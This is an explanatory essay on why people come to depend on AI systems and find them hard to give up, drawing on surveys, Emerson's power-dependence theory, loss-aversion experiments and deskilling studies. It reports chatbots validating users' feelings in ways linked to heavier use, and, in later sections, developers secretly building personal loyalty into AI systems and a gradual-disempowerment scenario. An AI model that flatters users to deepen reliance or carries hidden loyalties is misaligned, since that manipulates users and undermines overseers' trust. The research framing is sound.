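# Dependence on a closely coupled AI, and why people become unwilling to leave it

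## What dependence on an AI is, and what leaving would mean

Dependence on an AI means relying on an AI system for something that matters to you, and being able to stop only with great difficulty or loss. These systems are mostly chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to converse, write, plan and produce code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the most widely used in the United States. People turn to them for schoolwork, work, medical and money questions, and company. After a while, some people find that they can't easily do without the system, while others could but don't want to. Researchers study parts of this under names such as overreliance, problematic use, addiction and lock-in, but don't always define these terms the same way.

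### From use to dependence

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. One respondent asked a chatbot to work out where to eat, which is plain use, since the choice matters little. Another consulted one about "work, health, and life decisions", which is reliance: using an AI's output or support for something that matters to the person. Reliance can be sensible and easy to end. It becomes dependence when ending it would be very hard on the person, because they have lost the ability to do the thing themselves, have lost the alternatives, or want the AI too strongly. A respondent who was "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI" was dependent in this sense, if the statement is literally true.

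Attachment is an emotional bond to a particular AI. Someone who is attached seeks the AI out and feels distress when separated from it. For example, they might tell the same companion chatbot about their day every night at bedtime, and sleep badly when the service is down. A person can also be dependent on an AI without being attached to it. Of the 74 respondents who told Milton and colleagues that they felt dependent, only five used chatbots for anything like companionship.

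Close coupling describes only the form of the interaction, which is frequent, fast and two-way, with the AI taking part in forming the person's thoughts and decisions. A programmer types a line, accepts the assistant's next three, changes one and gets a new suggestion in reply, and this goes on all day. By evening it may be unclear who decided on the design. The same programmer might still work well alone the next morning, so a person can be closely coupled to an AI without depending on it, though a closely coupled user gets less practice at working alone.

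### Three kinds of leaving

Leaving can mean changing model, changing provider or giving up AI altogether. A person changes model when they move from one version of ChatGPT to the next, and changes provider when they cancel ChatGPT and take up Gemini. Someone who gives up AI goes back to search engines, colleagues and their own thinking. Which change is hardest depends on the user. A user who loves the way one version talks may mind a change of model most, while a user with two years of stored conversations will mind changing provider. A user who can no longer write a report unaided might change model and provider without trouble and still be unable to give up AI.

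Changing provider seems fairly common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national Elon University poll in which 51% of users had abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed poorly, and 41% of all US adults were using two or more. This is weak evidence about giving up AI altogether, since most people who drop a bad chatbot presumably switch to another.

Someone might not make one of these moves because they can't, or because they don't want to. A person who can't leave may be unable to write a report without the AI, while a person who doesn't want to leave could write it in an afternoon but would rather spend the time on something else. They look the same from outside because both keep using the AI. But practice or a better alternative might make it possible for the first person to leave, and the second may need no help. Many people are somewhere in between.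 One young adult in the chatbot study wanted to use AI but also wished they wanted it less. They reported turning to it "too quickly" while knowing that it would be good to do the work themselves.

Every form of leaving is something the user chooses to do. In withdrawal, someone else, usually the provider, removes the AI, and this can happen to users who had not considered leaving.

### The price of leaving

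The price of leaving is what a person would have to be given to stop using the AI and be no worse off in their own eyes. It is a bookkeeping device with three entries, all as the person judges them:

price of leaving = value with the AI − value without it + cost of the change

The value without the AI is the value of whatever the person would do instead. The effort of switching includes moving files, setting up new tools and struggling through the first few weeks.

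In an invented example, a freelance translator starts using an AI for her drafts. She measures everything over the coming year in one unit, so that she can add up one-off losses and continuing benefits. At first her working life is worth 100 to her with the AI and 80 without it, and the change itself would take away another 5, so she would lose 25 by leaving. A year later, the 100, the 80 and the 5 have all changed.

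| | At first | A year later | Added to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the AI | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Value without the AI | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Cost of the change | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| **Price of leaving** | **25** | **105** | **80** |

Of the 40 points in the top row, 30 come from a more capable AI and 10 from her growing attachment to it. Her value without the AI fell because she is out of practice at translating from a blank page. The change would cost more because her glossaries, stored preferences and habits are now all tied to one product. Her price rose by 80 in total, and only 30 of that comes from the AI's improvement. If only the AI's capability had changed, her price would be 55.

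The treatment of attachment here is debatable, since she enjoys working with the AI and that enjoyment has some value, even though it doesn't improve the translations. She has gone from 100 to 140, so the numbers don't show that she made a mistake. She may never feel the fall from 80 to 60 if the AI stays available, but she will if the subscription price doubles, the company changes the product, or the service closes.

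How much she would lose by leaving also depends on the kind of leaving. If she only wants to switch to a rival company's AI, the rival may be worth nearly as much to her, and most of the loss will come from the switch itself. Her lost skill hardly matters in that case, but it counts in full if she wants to give up AI altogether.

All three entries are her own estimates and can be wrong. If she hasn't noticed that her skill has slipped, she still values life without the AI at 80, puts her price at 85, and discovers the other 20 on her first day alone. The AI can also influence the estimates. She might ask it whether she could manage without it, or a year of approving replies might have raised her opinion of its judgement and of her own need for it. Milton and colleagues asked their respondents how 15 features of chatbot design affected their use. Only the way the chatbot validated their thoughts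 and feelings clearly separated those who felt dependent from the rest, and the dependent group said it had somewhat increased their use. In the Elon poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. The poll can't show how common such influence is, because people who don't notice it can't report it.

### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

When one party would lose a lot by leaving a relationship, that also matters to the other party. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) gives the standard sociological explanation. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, rather than to a person or group alone. Saying "X has power" is empty unless we also say over whom, and X's power over another party comes from what that party needs from X.

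The theory begins with dependence. A's dependence on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B helps A to reach, and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The costs of going elsewhere count too. Power is the amount of resistance on the other side that a party could potentially overcome. Emerson then equates the two:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

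Emerson's theory is about people and groups, so it fits the company that runs an AI better than it fits the model. The company's power over a user grows with what the user wants from the AI and shrinks as the user's alternatives increase. These correspond roughly to the "with" and "without" entries in the translator's sum. The user has very little power over the company, because a company with millions of subscribers loses very little when one of them cancels. Emerson calls the difference between the company's power and the user's the power advantage.

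Power in Emerson's sense is a potential, so a company can have it over a user without ever asking for anything. It becomes visible only when the company makes a demand that the user would rather refuse, such as a higher fee or worse terms, and the user gives in. It can also extend beyond the domain it came from. Emerson notes that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. By the same reasoning, a user who needs an AI for work might put up with demands unrelated to work.

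Emerson thought lopsided relations were unstable. In his example, a young woman badly wants to date, and a young man takes her out now and then while seeing others. He presses her for more than her strict upbringing allows. She can revise her moral views so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction, or she can lose interest in dating and take up a career, which reduces the young man's power. Cost reduction makes one demand less painful but leaves her just as exposed to the next. A chatbot user who dislikes a new policy on stored conversations does the same by gradually deciding that privacy was never so important. The user no longer minds the policy but is still just as dependent on the chatbot.

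In Emerson's theory, exactly four kinds of change restore balance. The weaker party can want the goal less or develop other sources for it. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives. The first two are the practical options for a single user. Emerson links the fourth to coalitions, because users who act together are harder to replace than one who acts alone. The theory predicts only the direction of these effects, and Emerson left it as an empirical question how wanting and alternatives combine.

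### An older worry

Emerson's remedies assume that some alternative still exists to cultivate. Writers had been imagining the case where none does for almost a century before him. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a treatise persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than people and would become their masters. Even the treatise's writer thought it was too late to destroy every machine, because people left without any machines or knowledge of mechanics would be extinct in six weeks. He proposed destroying the machines people could still spare, before they became more dependent. The Erewhonians decided to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

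E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) shows how such a hold might develop. People live underground in single rooms, and a world-spanning Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. They may visit the surface if they wear a respirator, but hardly anyone cares to, so when the authorities abolish respirators, only a few lecturers object. People who hadn't wanted to leave now can't. Then the Machine begins to fail. People complain about the spoiled music and the stinking bath water, but after a time they stop noticing. No one alive understands the Machine as a whole, and the apparatus that repairs it also needs repair. When everything stops, the heroine can still open her door, which is on a simple hinge, but she sees the panic in the tunnel and shuts the door again. Her bleak idea of life without the Machine was also wrong. She had been sure that nothing but ferns and a little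 grass could live on the surface, but her son, who had climbed out, says he met people there.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, applied the argument to real computers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how readily people credited it with empathy. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes the central passage of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that once a computer is thoroughly integrated into a structure, nobody can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into a human activity may be an irreversible commitment. He also argued that post-war society did not need the computer to survive. Government, business and industry embraced it uncritically, and the society that grew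 up around it then could not do without it. If he was right, being indispensable now does not prove that a technology was needed at the start.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly answered by replacing "computer" with "printing" in the same passage, which reads just as well. Writing and printing also became pervasive and irreversible, Kelly argued, and people came out better for it, so these properties alone are no reason to worry about AI. That seems right, but Emerson's theory suggests where the comparison weakens. Someone who can't do without one company's AI depends on that company, whereas someone who can't do without books depends on no particular printer and keeps the books they already have if a printer goes out of business.

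AI safety researchers have since taken up this worry. In *Position*, Kim, Lee and colleagues describe "AI lock-in", a process in which excessive reliance on AI erodes human skill and the ability to function independently, and leaves people and whole countries exposed when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They argue largely from scenarios and believe the process has already begun.

### How many people rely on AI, and how many call themselves dependent

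Half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center polling from June 2026 reported in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026). The Elon poll of 1,505 adults in May 2026 found that a higher share, 65%, had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The two polls' figures are close for ChatGPT (44% and 43%) but not for Gemini (24% and 38%), possibly because Google builds Gemini into products people already have, and not everyone counts that as using a chatbot.

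Much of this use is reliance in the full sense. In the Elon poll, 43% of users had used a chatbot for major decisions, and 49% said one had played a role in managing a medical condition. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (Kim, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a separate survey by the Washington Post and Elon University in which 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots. Half of those said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. The report also covers a poll of 1,110 young Korean job seekers, in which 31% said they turn first to a friend when they have a worry, 26% to generative AI and 18% to family.

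Figures for dependence are less reliable because they are self-reported. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of users thought they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In the same poll, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and only 8% said it had made it worse. So most of the users who felt overly dependent did not report that their critical thinking had got worse, and some may have thought it had improved.

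Among the young adults whom Milton and colleagues questioned in the summer of 2025, 74 of 290, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent. The researchers recruited through an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so that share can't be generalized to all young people. On the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure dependence, the 74 did not score as dependent. Those questionnaires borrow heavily from the study of addiction and cover absorption, distress and emotional need. The respondents instead described using the chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and letting it do their thinking when they were learning, making decisions or handling feelings. They opened a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not clearly longer. At least half of them strongly disagreed with the statement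 that they could not bear to lose access.

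## Capability and standing that people will not give up

Many people keep using an AI because they can do more with it. After a while they see that added ability as normal, and stopping feels like losing something of their own. A worker whose competitors all use AI may also have to go on using it to compete, even if she'd prefer that nobody had it.

### How a gain becomes normal

Suppose the freelance translator earned $4,000 a month before she had an AI and earns $5,000 with it. For the first few months she treats the extra $1,000 as a bonus. Then she moves to a flat that costs $800 a month more and promises her best client delivery within two days. The client starts planning product launches around that promise. If the AI disappeared now, her income would fall back to $4,000 but her rent would stay the same, so she would have $800 a month less for everything else than before she used AI.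 She would also have to break her promise to the client.

Her commitments have grown, so stopping would do real damage until she could undo them. She is also used to a higher income, and the $4,000 she once lived on without complaint would now seem like a pay cut. The commitments would matter even to someone who made decisions unemotionally. The change in what seems normal is psychological, and some of the best-known experiments on it used coffee mugs.

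The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested it on 44 students at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated amount of cash. Economic theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Then every second student received a Cornell mug, which the bookstore sold for $6. The mugs were handed out regardless of who valued them most, so about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.25 to sell, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.25 to $2.75.

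This might only mean that students dislike spending money. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991), by the same three researchers, describes an experiment that tests this possibility. It divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and could sell it, and buyers could purchase one. Choosers had no mug and chose, at each of a series of prices, between a mug and that amount of money. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, because both would go home with either a mug or cash. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to part with their mugs.

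The usual explanation is loss aversion. People judge an outcome as a change from some reference point, often what they already have, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size:

felt value of a gain of size x = x

felt value of a loss of size x = −λx, with λ of about 2

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ, the weight people give a loss relative to an equal gain, from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. So if an AI raises the translator's output from 10 pages a day to 15, and 15 becomes her reference point, losing the extra five pages counts about twice as much as gaining them did.

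Owning something can make losing it hurt more without making it more attractive. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, half of a class received pens, and everyone then rated the pens and several other gifts. The owners rated the pens no higher than the other students did. But when all the students could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the owners chose the pen, compared with 24% of the rest. By analogy, someone might refuse to give up an AI even if they think no better of it than when they started using it.

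Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a rival to the loss aversion explanation, a theory by Weaver and Frederick in which people are averse to bad deals. Someone who values a mug at $1 but believes it usually sells for $3 won't pay more than $1 for it, yet if they already own it they will hold out for $3, because they would feel cheated by less. If this is right, ownership adds less to a thing's value than the mug prices suggest.

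Electricity service is a closer comparison to an AI that someone has worked with for two years than a mug they have owned for a few minutes. Kahneman and colleagues report a survey of two groups of Californian power customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. The customers ranked six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% put their existing service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% discount. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% put their own service first, and only 5.8% wanted the better service for 30% more. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the second group may have learned to live with outages. If so, that is encouraging for people who give up AI, since they might also get used to having less capability.

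### What people would want for a month without AI

Economists use "willingness to accept" to mean the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated this amount for chatbots and similar tools in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the price at which half of the users would accept.

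That median was about $11 for a month without AI. The mean was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more, and 12% turned down even $500. The true mean is probably higher, since the researchers capped every price at $500. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high price. With other characteristics held equal, the median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, and about $9 higher for people who used AI for work than for those who didn't.

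The price has risen quickly, from a median of 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024 to a median of about $3 in July 2025, when the mean was $98. But the increase may have stalled. Nguyen (2026), in an update also called *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, while the number of users kept growing.

These offers were hypothetical, and people may answer carelessly when they know they won't have to go through with a deal. The offers also covered only a month. The translator could take a holiday or put off her hardest jobs for that long, but not for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the price for a year might be more than twelve times the monthly price.

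A larger problem with the figure is that someone's price can go up without the AI getting any better. Of the 80 points by which the translator's price of leaving rose, only 30 came from a more capable AI, but a survey like this one would count all 80 as benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the mean by the number of users and conclude that Americans gain about $172 billion a year from generative AI. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise. Their data can't show how much of the increase since 2025 comes from better AI.

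### Programmers who kept tasks back

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has better evidence than a hypothetical question, because it paid people to do real work without AI (METR, 2026). It wanted to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, not to study dependence. In August 2025 it started a new experiment with 57 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and they recorded how long it took. By February 2026, METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

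More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, even though METR paid by the hour and the slow version would have earned about $1,000 instead of about $100. A third compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

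METR offered $150 an hour in its first study but only $50 in this one. It thinks the pay cut probably contributed to the reluctance, but that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. It didn't vary the pay within the experiment, so it can't say how many would have come back for $150.

The press made the result sound more dramatic. *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026) reported that "most developers" would no longer work without AI, even on a limited number of tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) said that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate. METR did run the study, with 57 people who agreed to work without AI about half the time, and judged that the selection seemed to affect "a minority share of developers and of tasks". It had doubts about the results because the missing people and tasks were probably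 the ones for which AI helped most.

The raw results suggest a speedup but are very uncertain. METR expressed them as the change in task time when AI is allowed, so a negative number means AI saves time.

| METR's estimates | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten developers from the original study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
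| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than these figures, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

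The tools in the first row are now out of date, but the study still shows that developers can misjudge how a tool affects their speed. According to a blog post by Dubach, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks and believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. They would presumably have been reluctant to give up a tool that was slowing them down, so people's refusal to stop using a tool is weak evidence that it helps them. It is still some evidence, because they may have valued something other than speed, such as less tiring work, and the reluctant developers of late 2025 had better tools and may well have been right. When METR surveyed developers in May 2026, they said that AI made them twice as valuable to their organizations, according to The Next Web, but the misjudgments in the first study make it hard to know how much weight to give that number.

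When people refuse to work without AI, its benefit also becomes harder to measure. A fair comparison needs participants who will work without it, and the people who value AI most are the hardest to recruit.

### When everyone else has it too

How much a person loses by leaving an AI also depends on other people, because much of what people want from work, such as a contract, a university place or a promotion, depends on how they compare with others. An AI that raises everyone's performance equally may leave them all in the same position as before, or perhaps worse off if it costs money or erodes their skills.

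Suppose two translators, Ana and Ben, compete for the same clients. The numbers show how good each one's working life is.

| | Ben keeps the AI | Ben gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps the AI** | Ana 60, Ben 60 | Ana 90, Ben 40 |
| **Ana gives it up** | Ana 40, Ben 90 | Ana 70, Ben 70 |

If Ben keeps his AI, Ana gets 60 points by keeping hers and 40 by giving it up. If Ben gives his up, she gets 90 by keeping hers and 70 by giving it up. Either way she does better by keeping it, and so does Ben. They each end up with 60, but would each have 70 if neither had an AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. Ana would want 20 points in compensation to give up her AI alone, but she would sacrifice up to 10 points for both of them to give theirs up.

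The dilemma depends on the payoffs. It would disappear if AI made both translators so productive that they each got 80 by keeping it, because neither would then wish it away.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found this reversal in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that a randomly drawn offer might be carried out if their answers implied they would accept it. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of everyone taking part on the same campus. The amounts below are averages for current users.

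| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Other participants on campus get the same request, and some leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus leaves | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. When they asked users who felt this way why they stayed, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users cited a fear of missing out. A maps app did not show this pattern, as only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it.

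The averages hide a good deal of disagreement. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, meaning they would pay to get rid of it. The two ways of asking also gave different results. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without TikTok on campus, but only 33% said outright that they would prefer a world without it.

A chatbot seems closer to the map than to Instagram in this respect. People mostly use it alone, and not having one doesn't exclude them from social events. If AI creates a trap, it is more likely to do so through competition, as with Ana and Ben. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) tested this with parents of teenagers. In their two main experiments, 1,992 parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. When the share of other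 teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, parents were willing to pay over 60% more.

The researchers also told some of the parents about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they would pay almost exactly as much for the subscription as the other parents. They were, however, more likely to prefer a world in which no student could use AI: 57% did, compared with 44% of the parents who heard only about benefits.

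This is the best direct evidence that AI can produce such a trap, but it has limits. More than half of the parents who had not heard about the risk did not want a ban, so for them there may have been no trap. The experiment also concerned parents buying an AI for their children and did not ask anyone to give up an AI they already relied on. BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a summary from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, says that firms and countries are in the same kind of race. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

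AI could also trap people by weakening the alternatives they share. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot competes with a forum where people answer one another's questions, such as the programmers' site Stack Overflow. As people move to the chatbot, the forum has fewer contributors and becomes less useful to those who remain. In some cases, every user of the model's chatbot or forum would be better off if the chatbot had never existed, though a model shows only that such an outcome is possible. The name comes from a result about traffic, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey longer.

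People can't easily escape these traps alone, and a rule may not be enough to get them out together. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, studied Australian teenagers after the country banned social media accounts for under-16s. The teenagers said they would comply only once two out of three of their peers had. Too few complied, and the share later fell to about 5%.

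### Income and office that rest on an AI

Leaving an AI can be much harder for someone who has used it to replace other people. For example, the owner of a small company might employ 30 people to answer customers' questions. She keeps her staff while she tries an AI for this work, so if the provider doubles its fee, she can cancel and hand the work back to them. She then dismisses the staff, gives up their office and lowers her prices to match her lower costs. A year later the fee doubles. By then her former employees have other jobs, nobody left in the company knows how to handle a difficult complaint, and customers expect the lower prices. She could hire and train 30 new people, but the company might not survive the months that would take.

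In Emerson's terms, she has become more dependent because she no longer has alternatives. Her employees once had some power over her because they could quit or strike. She escaped that by replacing them with the AI, and now depends on the company that provides it. One supplier may be easier to deal with than 30 employees in an ordinary week. But the employees were unlikely to all leave on the same day, whereas the AI could stop working for every customer at once.

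The same reasoning applies to a person whose office depends on an AI. A minister who drafts every decision with one can probably still call on civil servants, but a minister who has dismissed them may have to give up the job along with the AI. The extreme case is a ruler. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and have had to keep enough of them content. A ruler who replaced them with AI would no longer need their consent, but would depend on the AI and on whoever could alter it or turn it off. To go back, he would have to give weapons and authority to people he had pushed aside, so he might keep the AI even after he stopped trusting it.

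In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how someone might get into that position. They argue that the need for human cooperation has been a check on coups, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken it. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for its own use. These arguments concern what future systems would make possible. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but it also suggests why someone who had seized power this way would find it hard to give up the AI.

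### Whole societies that cannot go back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any coup. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and a state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

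Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, the second of these supports would weaken, and much of the first would weaken with it. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend. Each company would still have good reasons to replace workers with AI. AI systems can be copied cheaply, while a person takes years to train, and a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, so fewer people would be able to take the work back. The state might be unable to help, because companies that had grown rich on AI would use their money to influence it.

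In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Every company and government would be in the same trap as Ana and Ben, and neither outcome requires an AI to plot against anyone or disobey its developers.

The two percentages are evidence about today's economy, and most of the rest is a forecast. Labour's steady share of income can count against that forecast, since a century of new machines did not reduce the share. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with others, whereas AI may come to do almost all mental work better than people. If they are wrong and people keep some kinds of work that the economy needs, people also keep some of their influence.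 The parents' experiment supports one step in the argument, that people adopt AI under pressure from others even though many of them would prefer a general ban. It can't show that the process would end in a permanent loss of control.

Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about AI that works too well, Kim and colleagues worry about what happens when it stops working. In their position paper on AI lock-in, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they describe scenarios that extend to national infrastructure failing when a country loses access to AI. They think service failures or international conflict could make the danger much worse. They want AI safety researchers to treat dependence as a problem in its own right, alongside making systems behave as intended and regulating their effects on jobs. Their scenarios can illustrate how a failure might unfold, but they don't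 establish how likely it is.

### Whether competition limits this power

An obvious reply is that customers can choose among several AI providers. If one raises its fees or makes unpleasant demands, they can go to another, and a provider that knows this will be careful. This follows from Emerson, since customers with better alternatives depend less on any one supplier.

There is some evidence for this among ordinary users. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average person used 2.6 different AI products. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much money they would require to give up AI, and using several products made no significant difference either, so the products may be easy to substitute for one another. Providers also seem to collect only a small part of what users say AI is worth to them. The $172 billion a year is for Americans alone,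 whereas the researchers cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for consumer spending worldwide in 2025. One would expect competing providers to charge low fees, although companies also sometimes charge little while building a customer base.

But competition among providers protects people only from a particular provider. It doesn't bring back the translator's lost practice, and it increases the pressure on Ana and Ben, because better and cheaper AI gives each of them more reason to keep up with the other. It also does little against someone who alone controls a more capable system than anyone else can buy. The owner who dismissed her 30 employees might find another provider within weeks, if switching isn't too costly, but she would still have nobody to do the work if an outage, a new law or a general rise in prices affected all providers at once.

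## Skills that fade when the AI does the work

Leaving became harder for the translator partly because she was out of practice. Researchers call this deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Deskilling can reinforce itself, because someone who has lost some skill has more reason to hand over the next task.

### How the loop works

Suppose an AI drafts contracts slightly better than the translator does. She stops writing her own drafts and corrects the AI's instead. A year later she has become slow at contracts, and the AI's drafts now seem much better than anything she could write, so she hands over the instruction manuals as well. The AI's lead grew because she got worse, and the AI itself may not have improved at all.

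This loop isn't inevitable. Correcting drafts might be enough practice to keep her skill, or she might keep it but find unaided work more tiresome, which would make her unwilling to leave rather than unable. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how that could happen. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, doing the same task by hand seems to take far too long, and each task they hand over makes the next more tempting to hand over. People who always have help may also never find out what they can do alone.

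There is some evidence that using AI reduces some kinds of practice but not others. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed programmers about their impressions of working with and without AI, and they rated 12 of 26 activities and experiences differently. With AI, they reported spending less time reading documentation, stepping through code line by line to find faults, and discussing problems with colleagues. They reported practically no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently, although the result for hard problems only just passed the statistical test.

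### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The best-known experiment on unaided performance took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

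| Average score out of 100, adjusted | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam scores.

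Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mainly from students copying answers instead of working them out. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm. When it tended to make logical errors on a practice problem, students did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't help students who copy its answers.

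These students learned less than their classmates, rather than losing a skill they already had. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the gap lasted.

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized trials in which adults answered questions on fractions or reading. Some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three questions.

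| Last three questions, without AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The smaller fractions trial probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The larger trial removed this bias by testing everyone without help at the start. Its gap in solved questions was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the smaller trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

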